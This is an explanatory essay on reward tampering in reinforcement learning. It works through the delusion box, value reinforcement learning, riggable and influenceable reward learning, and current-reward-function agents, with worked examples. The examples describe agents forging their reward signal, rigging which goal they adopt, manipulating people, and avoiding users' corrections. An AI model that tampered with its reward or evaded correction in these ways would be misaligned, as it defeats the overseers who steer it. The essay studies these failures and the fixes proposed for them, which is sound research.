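# Acting safely when reward is only evidence of the intended goal

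## Reward as a goal and reward as evidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave from numerical scores that follow its actions. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could learn from its owner's ratings. At any moment the vacuum is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge and the dirt on the floor. It picks an action, such as driving under the sofa or returning to its dock. After each run, the owner rates it on a phone, 1 for good or 0 for poor, and this number is the reward signal. The vacuum's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and the vacuum learns by changing this policy based on the ratings.

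The vacuum's owner wants a clean and reasonably peaceful home, and the ratings are only a rough measure of how well each run achieved that. The true reward is how good an outcome is according to the designers' or users' intended goal, whether or not anything reports it. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. A run that pushes dust behind a bookcase, where the owner never looks, has a high observed reward and a low true reward.

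Most reinforcement learning agents do not account for the gap between reward and the intended goal. Since about 2011, a smaller line of research has designed agents that do, by treating reward as information about the goal. The hard cases are those where the information is wrong or missing, or where the agent can tamper with it.

### Two readings of the same number

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. On this reading, reward is itself the goal. If the vacuum can log in to the owner's account and submit its own ratings, then doing so all day is an excellent policy by the agent's own standard.

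On the second reading the reward signal is an observation about a hidden quantity, and the agent tries to maximise the hidden quantity. It starts with several candidate utility functions, each a rule that assigns a value to every state of the world, and with a probability for each candidate, its prior. When a reward arrives, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(U | reward) = P(reward | U) × P(U) / P(reward)

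The agent's revised probabilities are its posterior. A reward-as-evidence agent is one that works this way and then pursues its best estimate of the goal.

Suppose the vacuum's designers allow for two goals. The owner may care mostly about clean floors (prior 0.6) or mostly about quiet during working hours (prior 0.4). The vacuum does a loud, thorough run at ten in the morning and gets a poor rating. An owner who cares about floors would rate such a run poor 20% of the time, and an owner who cares about quiet would do so 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for floors and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for quiet. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives a posterior of 0.25 for floors and 0.75 for quiet.

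That changes what the vacuum should do. Suppose a loud run is worth 10 if the goal is clean floors and 0 if the goal is quiet, while a slow, soft run is worth 4 if the goal is clean floors and 8 if the goal is quiet. Before the rating, the loud run had the higher expected value, 6 against 5.6. After the rating, the soft run has the higher expected value, 7 against 2.5.

The vacuum could also send itself a good rating after another loud run. If its model of the world includes the fact that it sent the rating, the rating would have been 1 whichever goal the owner has. Both likelihoods equal 1, so the posterior stays at 0.25 and 0.75 and the vacuum gains nothing from the forgery. This is most of the appeal of the second reading. But treating reward as evidence protects an agent from bad evidence only to the extent that the agent can tell where the evidence came from. If the vacuum mistakes the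 forged rating for the owner's, it applies the ordinary likelihoods for a good rating, 0.8 and 0.1, and the probability of "clean floors" rises from 25% to about 73%.

### From the delusion box to value learning

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau generalised the forged rating. They worked with idealised agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Between the agent and the world they placed a "delusion box", a function that the agent programs to rewrite observations before they reach it. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can set it to return the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

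The paper's argument that a reward maximiser will do this compares two expected rewards. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box yields at least P, and leaving it alone yields at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent with r̄ = 0.5 will have switched to using the box by the time P passes two-thirds, and one with r̄ = 0.9 by about 0.91. A higher r̄ raises the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as r̄ is below the maximum reward of 1, and exploration can bring P as close to 1 as needed.

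Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others, which seek a fixed goal defined on their observations, accurate predictions of their observations, and knowledge, respectively. Only the knowledge-seeker avoids using the box constantly, because it gains from observations it could not have predicted, and the box returns only what the agent put in. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", which are less formal than theorems with proofs. They also considered what happens when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, the optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. So we can't assume that an agent with a forged reward will be harmless, since it can still reason and observe, and it has a reason to protect itself.

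Gaining observed reward by interfering with the signal or its source is usually called wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the word to rats that neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent finds the most probable model given its past actions and observations, then evaluates that model's hidden states, weighting each by its probability. Hibbard compares this to an owner who can't see or hear their dogs but is content in the belief that they are probably resting in the kitchen. An owner who cares about the dogs has a reason to avoid anything that would make that belief less accurate.

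The formal example works the same way. Three binary variables cycle through a pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the value of the one variable it cannot see, and 0 otherwise. It also has a switch that overwrites its sensors. The agent leaves the switch off because turning it on would make it miss the breaks in the pattern and guess less accurately, and a guess no better than chance scores only 0.5 on average.

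Hibbard acknowledges three limits. His case rests on two examples, not on a proof about a broad class of agents. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer gains by looking. The designers also have to specify what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and their terms may not match anything in it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard added that errors in the model carry over into the utility function. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter raised a different difficulty in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), showing that some utility functions over states directly favor self-delusion. If the state includes the delusion box's setting and the function counts reward as it leaves the box, the deluded states have the highest utility. Moving utility into the world model therefore helps only if the function depends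 on the right part of the world.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, took up the question of where the utility function comes from. Dewey's value learner has a probability distribution over utility functions and revises it as its history of actions and observations grows. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h)

where h runs over possible future histories and U over the candidate utility functions. In words, as *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule, each future counts in proportion to its probability, and the agent scores it with the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that future came about.

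*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent that pursues reward with one that evaluates plans using a utility function. If a box issues rewards, an agent whose task is to get high numbers out of it has a motive to hack it. An agent that instead uses the current box to score the expected outcome of each plan will give "hack the box" a low score. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this one change eliminates wireheading when so many patches fail. However, an agent that learns that value lies in what humans want may still find it easier to change the humans, and the paper gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

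Such a motive can enter the formula through P(U | h). This probability depends on the history, which the agent's actions shape, so a future can score well because the agent has come to believe that its goal is easy to satisfy. For the vacuum, this would mean steering the evidence towards whichever owner is easier to please. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out the conditions under which this becomes a problem for certain agents.

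### Evidentialism about reward

The most recent philosophical version of the idea starts from human and animal motivation. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk to a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in us corresponds to the textbook reward function. In textbooks, reward is both the signal that drives learning, which suggests something simple and innate, and what the agent ultimately tries to get.

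If reward is just the innate signal from food, sex or injury, then love and science are only means to stimulation, and the best life consists of pressing a button that triggers the signal. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how people acquire those goals, and the natural explanation is a learning process that already needs a target. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind optimises a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that reward signals are evidence about it. Depth perception works similarly, in that signals on the retina update an estimate of distance but are not themselves the thing being estimated. Someone who wants a donut less after reading "600 calories" has revised their estimate of its basic value without tasting anything new.

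The proposal does not depend on explicit Bayesian calculation. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow each state. After each step it corrects the estimate using the error r + V(next state) − V(current state), where r is the reward received. A mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese raises its estimate for the sound. De Font-Reaulx notes that when r is only evidence, the same rule still converges on the true values if r is right on average, in the simple case where each state has its own table entry. It does not converge on them when the signal is systematically misleading, as when the goal is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. For AI safety, the talk concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because it would be manufacturing misleading evidence about its own target. The same condition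 limits this conclusion to agents that can recognise the evidence as manufactured.

In the comments on Steven Byrnes's post *Reward Function Design*, a user called paul_dfr, apparently de Font-Reaulx, used similar language to distinguish "constitutive" from "evidential" interpretations of reward. The signal is what the agent optimises under the constitutive interpretation and only an indication of it under the evidential one. Byrnes was unpersuaded, arguing that the reward function is whatever occupies the reward slot in a given algorithm, that how a trained agent relates to it is a question for computer science, and that interpreting it differently doesn't change what the code does. Byrnes asked for an algorithm of each kind. In reply, paul_dfr named temporal-difference learning as constitutive and sketched an evidential alternative in which the agent sees the hidden value plus random error,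 but admitted that no well-known algorithm fits that description well.

I think Byrnes's demand is fair and that the designs of Dewey and Hibbard partly meet it, because their equations show which quantity the agent maximises.

The distinction is less informative about systems that were not built to follow such an equation. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that optimise reward. Such an agent neither pursues reward as a goal nor treats it as evidence of one.

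### Four ways a signal can be unreliable

Random noise is the mildest fault. The owner sometimes taps the wrong button, but these errors average out over many runs. With a good prior, an agent can even correct a single reading. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true value is usually within a few units of zero, and the signal adds or subtracts exactly 10 with equal probability. A reading of 10.3 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.3, because the alternative, 20.3, is so improbable. Noise can still mislead an agent that picks the option with the highest reading, because that reading is likely to have been raised by noise.

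Systematic errors in reward do not average out as ratings accumulate. The owner never looks behind the bookcase, so every run that hides dust there earns a good rating, and more ratings make an agent that trusts them more confident in the wrong conclusion. Later work models this fault formally, with observed reward that differs from true reward in particular states.

Sometimes the agent gets no reward signal, because the owner is on holiday or the goal concerns something the agent can't observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation without directly perceiving the results. A missing signal need not mislead the agent, but it can be ambiguous, because an owner who stops rating may be away, satisfied, or fed up with the app.

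The remaining fault is the agent's influence over its signal, as with the delusion box, the forged rating and the drug. Influence often produces corruption, but it differs from a fault like the blind spot behind the bookcase, whose size doesn't depend on what the vacuum prefers, because an agent that controls its signal can make the error as large as its policy requires. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sort the sources of misalignment more finely and include badly specified reward functions and shifts between the situations an agent learned from and those it later meets.

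### Two senses of "emergency"

"Emergency" is not a standard technical term in this literature, and it can mean two different things. In the first sense, the reward signal fails while the agent is acting, and the agent must decide what to do before anyone can repair it. For example, the vacuum finds water spreading towards a power strip while the owner is away and the ratings have stopped. In the comments on Byrnes's post, paul_dfr suggested that an agent unsure of its reward signal would hesitate before irreversible actions, because later evidence might show that it had misjudged what was valuable. Hesitating is sensible when waiting does little harm, but here waiting can also do irreversible damage, so the agent has to compare the risks of acting on a doubtful goal with the risks of doing nothing.

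In the second sense, the designers face the emergency. A deadline forces them to use a safety method before they have finished testing it, as if the vacuum's maker had to ship by Christmas with a half-tested filter for forged ratings. The maker has to decide under pressure whether to release the vacuum, even though the ratings may be working as well as ever and the vacuum may have all the time it needs.

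## A chess player that learns its goal from its reward

Dewey's value learner needs a rule for updating its probabilities over goals from evidence, but Dewey left that rule to the designer. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter used the reward signal as the evidence. Their running example is a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A weak program can earn the 1 only by winning, but a sufficiently capable one could alter its reward sensor to always read 1, which is a simple form of wireheading. They wanted an agent that people can steer with rewards, like any reinforcement learner, but that has no reason to tamper with the sensor.

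### What the player believes

A referee watches the board and issues the true reward, u*(s). The state of the world after the agent's move is s, and u* is the intended utility function, which the agent does not know. The true reward passes through the agent's sensor, and the agent receives only the sensor's output, the observed reward r. The sensor's condition is part of s. An intact sensor passes the true reward on unchanged, while a sensor stuck at 1 always outputs 1. The agent acts once, lands in one state and gets one reward, which keeps the mathematics simple.

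The agent has two sets of probabilities. It uses the first, B, to predict what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s. Any agent that plans ahead for reward needs these probabilities. If the agent models its sensor correctly, for example, then B(1 | s) = 1 in every state where the sensor is stuck at 1.

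The second set, C, covers the goal. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the intended utility function. Each candidate makes an exact prediction about the referee, namely that state s will earn the number u(s). The probability that C gives to a reward r in state s, written C(r | s), is therefore the combined prior of all the candidates with u(s) = r. When a reward arrives, the agent discards every candidate that predicted a different number and rescales the rest:

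C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

This would be a straightforward use of Bayes' rule if r were the referee's number, but the agent never sees that number, so it uses the observed reward instead.

The value of an action combines the two sets of beliefs:

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) B(r | s) Σᵤ C(u | s, r) u(s)

As in Dewey's formula, the agent scores each possible outcome by what it would believe about the goal after reaching it.

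### Why learning the goal is not enough

Suppose the agent simply takes the action with the highest V. Look at the last sum in the formula. After reward r, the only candidates left are those with u(s) = r, so every surviving candidate values the state at exactly r, and their average is r too. The formula shrinks to

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

which is the expected observed reward. The agent reasons about goals throughout and ends up choosing exactly what a reward maximiser would choose. (The step needs at least one candidate that fits each possible reward. Otherwise the posterior is zero divided by zero.)

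A small version of the chess game shows how this happens. The agent can steer the game into a neutral position or a lost one, and it can set its sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one, u₁, assigns −1 to a loss, while the other, u₂, assigns +1. The agent's prior sensibly favors the true function, with probability 2/3 for u₁ and 1/3 for u₂.

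The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates, so steering towards it honestly has a value of 0. If the agent instead loses on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1, it will certainly observe a 1. This rules out u₁, which predicted −1, and the posterior for u₂ becomes (1/3)/(1/3) = 1. Under u₂, a loss is worth 1, so the action has a value of 1 and the agent takes it. The agent has arranged its evidence to favour the less likely goal because that goal is easier to satisfy.

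The vacuum cleaner that recognised its own forged rating avoided this mistake because its likelihoods allowed for the forgery. The chess player has the same knowledge in B, but C does not account for it. The obvious fix is to give C a model of how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent with such a model could maximise the referee's number directly and would need no further protection. But they doubt that designers could write the model, especially for an agent whose internal representation of the world nobody can read, such as a neural network.

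*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for reward maximisers that act over many steps and observe only part of the world. If such an agent can rewire its reward above every genuine reward, rewiring is its best available action whatever it believes.

### Making the two beliefs agree

Everitt and Hutter use the disagreement between B and C as an alarm. When the sensor is intact, the two should give the same probabilities to every reward, because the observed reward is the referee's number. When the sensor is stuck at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C still gives it only the combined prior of the candidates that really value the state at 1. So they allow the agent an action only if

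B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action could lead to. Among the allowed actions, the agent takes the one with the highest V. Nobody has to list which movements of the agent's limbs would amount to tampering, since the test uses only probabilities that the agent already has.

The proof that this removes the incentive is short. Take an allowed action and ask what the agent expects to believe about some candidate u after it sees its reward in state s:

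Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) × C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) Σᵣ C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The first step replaces B with C, as the constraint permits, and writes out Bayes' rule. C(r | s, u) is 1 for the reward that u predicts and 0 for all others, so it sums to 1. On average, then, the agent's later belief in u equals its present belief. Putting that back into the formula for V gives

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵤ C(u) u(s)

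The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation of an action's value. The agent values an action by the state it leads to, using its present beliefs about the goal, so it gains nothing by changing the sensor's reading.

In the chess example, losing with the sensor stuck at 1 now fails the test, because a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but 1/3 under C. Losing with an intact sensor passes, and its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position still has a value of 0, so the agent keeps playing.

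The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to open the door should not change one's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Wireheading is like opening the door while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

An agent that maximises the final formula without the constraint would work for a single decision. Over many decisions, it would either keep its prior forever or pursue a slightly different goal after each update. In the second case, it would have a reason to stop itself from learning, since its later self would pursue a goal different from its current one. The constrained agent has no such reason, because it scores each future by the beliefs it will hold in that future.

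### How far the result reaches

To check the theory, Everitt and Hutter built a toy world with 20 states: five ordinary situations, each with four possible sensor settings. The sensor was either intact, reversing the sign of every reward, stuck at −3, or stuck at 3. There were seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent could go directly to any state. A reward maximiser always went to a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only from the allowed actions, which under most parameter settings led only to states with an intact sensor. The experiment confirms that the formulas behave as the proof requires, but it is weak evidence that the approach would work in practice, because the designers wrote the agent's model of its sensor by hand.

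The toy world also shows where C might come from. The designers started with B and two well-chosen states in which they knew the sensor was intact. B and C have to match in those states, which gives a set of linear equations for the unknown priors. The two states were enough to recover all ten priors. It is an open question what happens when the list of candidates is infinite, or when no prior over them matches B exactly.

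The theorem covers one action and one reward, and it assumes that at least one action passes the test. The second assumption is strong because the test applies to every state the action could lead to, however unlikely, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the sensor fails. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the match could instead hold on average over states, but they leave the question open.

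The assumption matters most in an emergency. If the sensor jams through no fault of the agent, B predicts the jammed reading wherever the agent goes and C does not, so there may be no action that passes. The design removes a motive for breaking the sensor, but if no action passes, it doesn't specify what the agent should do once the sensor is broken.

The theorem also does not rule out self-deception that happens by accident or is caused by someone else. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test there. Everitt and Hutter also list this sensor, and one that swaps 1 and −1, as allowed in the lost position, but their own definition excludes both. The swapped sensor, for instance, would show a 1 with probability 2/3, while C gives it probability 1/3. This error does not affect the theorem. For the cases the theorem leaves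 open, they assume that self-deception usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent has no reason to make if it gains nothing.

### Conservation of expected ethics

The middle step of the proof, in which the expected later belief equals the present one, has a history of its own. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, called the principle conservation of expected ethics and wrote it as

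E[P(u | a)] = P(u)

for every candidate goal u and every action a. Beliefs about facts obey a law like this automatically if the believer follows Bayes' rule. Anyone who expects to be more confident of something tomorrow should be more confident of it today. Beliefs about goals need not obey it, because the designer chooses the rule that turns an agent's experiences into goals, and the designer may choose badly.

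Armstrong gives the example of an agent split evenly between two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split, causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. The principle forbids this by requiring an agent that knows it would be told "cake" to value cake already.

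In the same paper, Armstrong found a gap in the simple equation. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts, so it expects to make three of the easier one and score 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the right goal is whichever one is harder. Learning this would lower its expected score to 1, so it avoids the source. The equation doesn't rule this out, because the agent's belief in each goal would average 0.5 whether or not it listened. Armstrong therefore required the equality to hold given any fact the agent might learn, but conceded that this might be too strong to be useful and that it was unclear how to build such an agent. Everitt and Hutter's version is closer to this stricter form, since it must hold in each possible state separately.

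A year later, Armstrong (2016) gave a blunter counterexample in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*. An agent that learns its goal from human answers could build a machine that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other. If the agent was evenly split between the two answers beforehand, its expected belief does not change, so it satisfies the simple principle while learning nothing about what people wanted.

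### A robot that can set its own goal

These problems become more serious when an agent learns its goal and acts on it at the same time. The household robot in *Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) is meant either to cook or to wash, and at first it doesn't know which. Two uncooked pizzas are one square north of the robot, and a splash of mud is one square south. A lever one square west sets its goal to washing, and a lever two squares east sets it to cooking. Each pizza cooked is worth 0.5 if the goal is cooking, cleaning the mud is worth 0.5 if the goal is washing, and every turn subtracts 0.05 under either goal. The robot scores its whole run by the goal in force at the end, or by an even mixture of the two if it has touched neither lever.

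By its own count, its best plan is to cook the pizzas and then walk over and push the cooking lever. The table compares this plan with two simpler ones.

| Plan | Score if the goal is cooking | Score if the goal is washing | Robot's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then push the cooking lever | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, wash, then stop | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

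The robot prefers the plan with the lowest score under both goals. The walk to the lever achieves nothing in the kitchen and serves only to make the cooking count for more.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave this fault a general definition. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. For any policy π, one can then compute the reward function that the agent should expect to end up with:

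Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, whether the agent computes it at the start or partway through, and riggable otherwise. The robot with levers has a riggable process because walking east guarantees that the result is cooking, and walking west guarantees that it is washing.

If the robot's owner replaces the eastern lever and the western lever is removed, the robot can no longer choose the answer, because the owner already wants either cooking or washing, with equal probability. If the robot cooks first and then visits the owner only for approval, half the time it will hear that it should have been washing. This lowers its expected score from 0.45 to 0.30, so the pointless walk is no longer worthwhile.

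Armstrong and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every goal it might learn. If a process is riggable, the candidate reward functions can be swapped for others, with the learning rule unchanged, so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative under all of them. A riggable agent may therefore behave well with one set of goals and absurdly with another. In their simplest example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent, knowing that the mother will say "banker", worth 10, and the father "doctor", worth 1. Asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that scores 9 and asking the father would score only 1.

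Unriggable learning still leaves room for manipulation. Suppose the household robot can ask either the owner, two squares to the east, or an infant, one square to the west, who answers at random. It accepts the first answer it hears. Each is equally likely to say "cook" or "wash", so the expected goal is the same whichever one it asks. But because the infant is closer, the robot's expected score, by its own count, is 0.6 if it asks the infant and 0.5 if it asks the owner, so it asks the infant and adopts the random answer as its goal.

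In a second, worse example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, the chance that the reward is for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

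To exclude such cases, Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change, and the agent's history merely tells it which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ runs over the possible environments. Learning from the owner alone fits this definition. Learning from whoever answers first does not. In a home where the infant would say "cook" and the owner would say "wash", the goal depends on where the robot walks, so no fact about that home settles it.

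Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is true only in a formal sense. If the set of environments is large enough, one can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions. The construction may need strange goals. For example, with two advisers who answer independently, the goal in the environment where both would say "banker" is 1.5 times "banker" minus 0.5 times "doctor". The equivalence is useful for proofs, but it doesn't guarantee that an unriggable agent is learning a goal that anyone intended.

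### The answer it would have received

Armstrong and colleagues also give a recipe for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can find out what that function was but can't change it. If it is told to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can put in its own. The remedy is to tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own function in, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

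In general, the designers pick a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes the one it would have learned by following that policy. The agent has to work out, or find out, what that goal would have been, but it doesn't have to follow the policy to do so.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with the career example. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one square above the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one square below. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, or an even mixture if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial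 and error. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The scores below are for each agent's best policy, judged by the mother's answer.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
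| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" if asked, so it avoids both to keep half the money's value, and scores 4.9 by its own count.

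The comparison favours the counterfactual agent, because the researchers judged correctness by the mother's word, which is the rule that agent follows. The experiment shows how far an influenceable agent can drift from an intended source of instructions, but it can't show that the mother was the right source. *Reward function learning* acknowledges this limitation, noting that a process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what the owner wants and then does the opposite.

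*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a more practical example. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses a point each time it checks an ID, and each time a human catches it giving a wristband to someone too young, but humans check only 1% of guests. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband. The fix is to make the drink reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs, which amounts to whether the guest is old enough. The robot then serves only guests it believes are old enough, without having to check every ID.

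Armstrong and O'Rourke also identify the main drawback of this method. If humans are supposed to control the agent through some event, such as handing out a wristband or pressing a button, an agent that responds to what would have happened does not respond to what they actually do. They offer an alternative that rewards the robot according to an event it can neither influence nor tell apart from the real one. At the concert, drinks would count only for the 1% of guests whom humans check.

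Uninfluenceable learning also depends on a fact that may not exist. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, one reader argued that an agent could keep learning about values separate from acting in the world, ask the most informative questions, and follow its best guess in the meantime. Armstrong replied that when an AI asks people what they want, it learns about their preferences, they learn about their own preferences, and they form new ones. Armstrong thinks forming new preferences is indispensable because human preferences are so incomplete, but that it is also how an AI could manipulate people. The reader answered that an agent has no reason to ask leading questions if it cannot expect its questions to shift its beliefs on average, and Armstrong pointed out that this condition is the definition of unriggable learning.

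*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a reward as uninfluenceable if, whatever the system does, people's preferences develop as they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition does not need a fixed fact and allows people to change their minds, but it would also count helpful advice as influence whenever the advice changes what someone wants.

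### Judging the future by today's reward function

The designs so far treat the goal as something to discover. In an older approach, the agent judges plans by its current reward function, as Demski and Garrabrant's agent does with its current reward box. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call it current-reward-function optimisation in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary agent at time k plans to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function installed then, so one way it can score well is by changing Θₜ. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, scoring every future state with the function it has when it decides. *The Veto Variable*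 (2026) summarises an earlier theorem that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function.

The reward function may still change between decisions, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it plans for that. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but they mistakenly installed a function that rewards rocks. The user will correct the function if the agent passes by. The grid also has switches that let the agent change the rewards itself.

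An ordinary reward maximiser flips the switches until both rocks and diamonds earn a reward, then collects both. A second agent uses its current reward function to plan and anticipates how changing that function would affect its later behaviour. It doesn't flip the switches, but it also avoids the user, because a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks. It therefore keeps collecting rocks instead of diamonds. The third agent also uses its current function, but it plans as if it will always use that function to choose its actions. It has no reason to avoid or seek out the correction, so it doesn't walk around the user, gets the right function and collects diamonds.

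Armstrong's 2015 paper had used algebra to reach a similar kind of indifference. When an agent switches from goal u to goal v, it receives a constant reward equal to what it could have expected under u, minus what it can now expect under v. This reward cancels any gain or loss from the switch, so the agent does not try to cause or prevent it. The agent pursues u until the switch and v afterwards. Armstrong noted that such an agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its current goal.

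Two kinds of uninfluenceable learner do well on the same grid. One treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended goal. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. The other uses the counterfactual method, with a default policy of walking to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict the result and collect diamonds.

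These learners plan ahead for goals they may turn out to have, which may make them more careful about side effects than an agent that plans only by its current function. But Everitt and colleagues describe how each can ignore a correction. The first depends on a likelihood that the designers wrote, and if that likelihood is wrong, it may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. The second ignores any correction that the user would not have made under the default policy, which is a serious drawback in an emergency. If the agent starts a fire and the user shouts a new instruction, the agent ignores it, because there would have been no fire under the default policy. The agent that uses its current function and doesn't plan around changes would accept the new instruction, because it has no incentive to influence which function comes next.

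Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two in an agent that learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process and is indifferent to changes in that process. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace the process with a rule that returns the currently installed reward function.

All of this depends on two assumptions. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, for some of the designs, the function must carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent may tamper with it to see how the user reacts.

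The current-function approach also requires a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. The chess player starts without one and has only a referee's verdicts, which arrive one at a time. Value reinforcement learning was designed for this case. Even an agent that has such a function can go wrong if the function scores what the agent sees. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and a function that counts visible diamonds will reward it for doing so, however carefully the agent preserves that function. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

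## A robot whose reward sensor fails in some places

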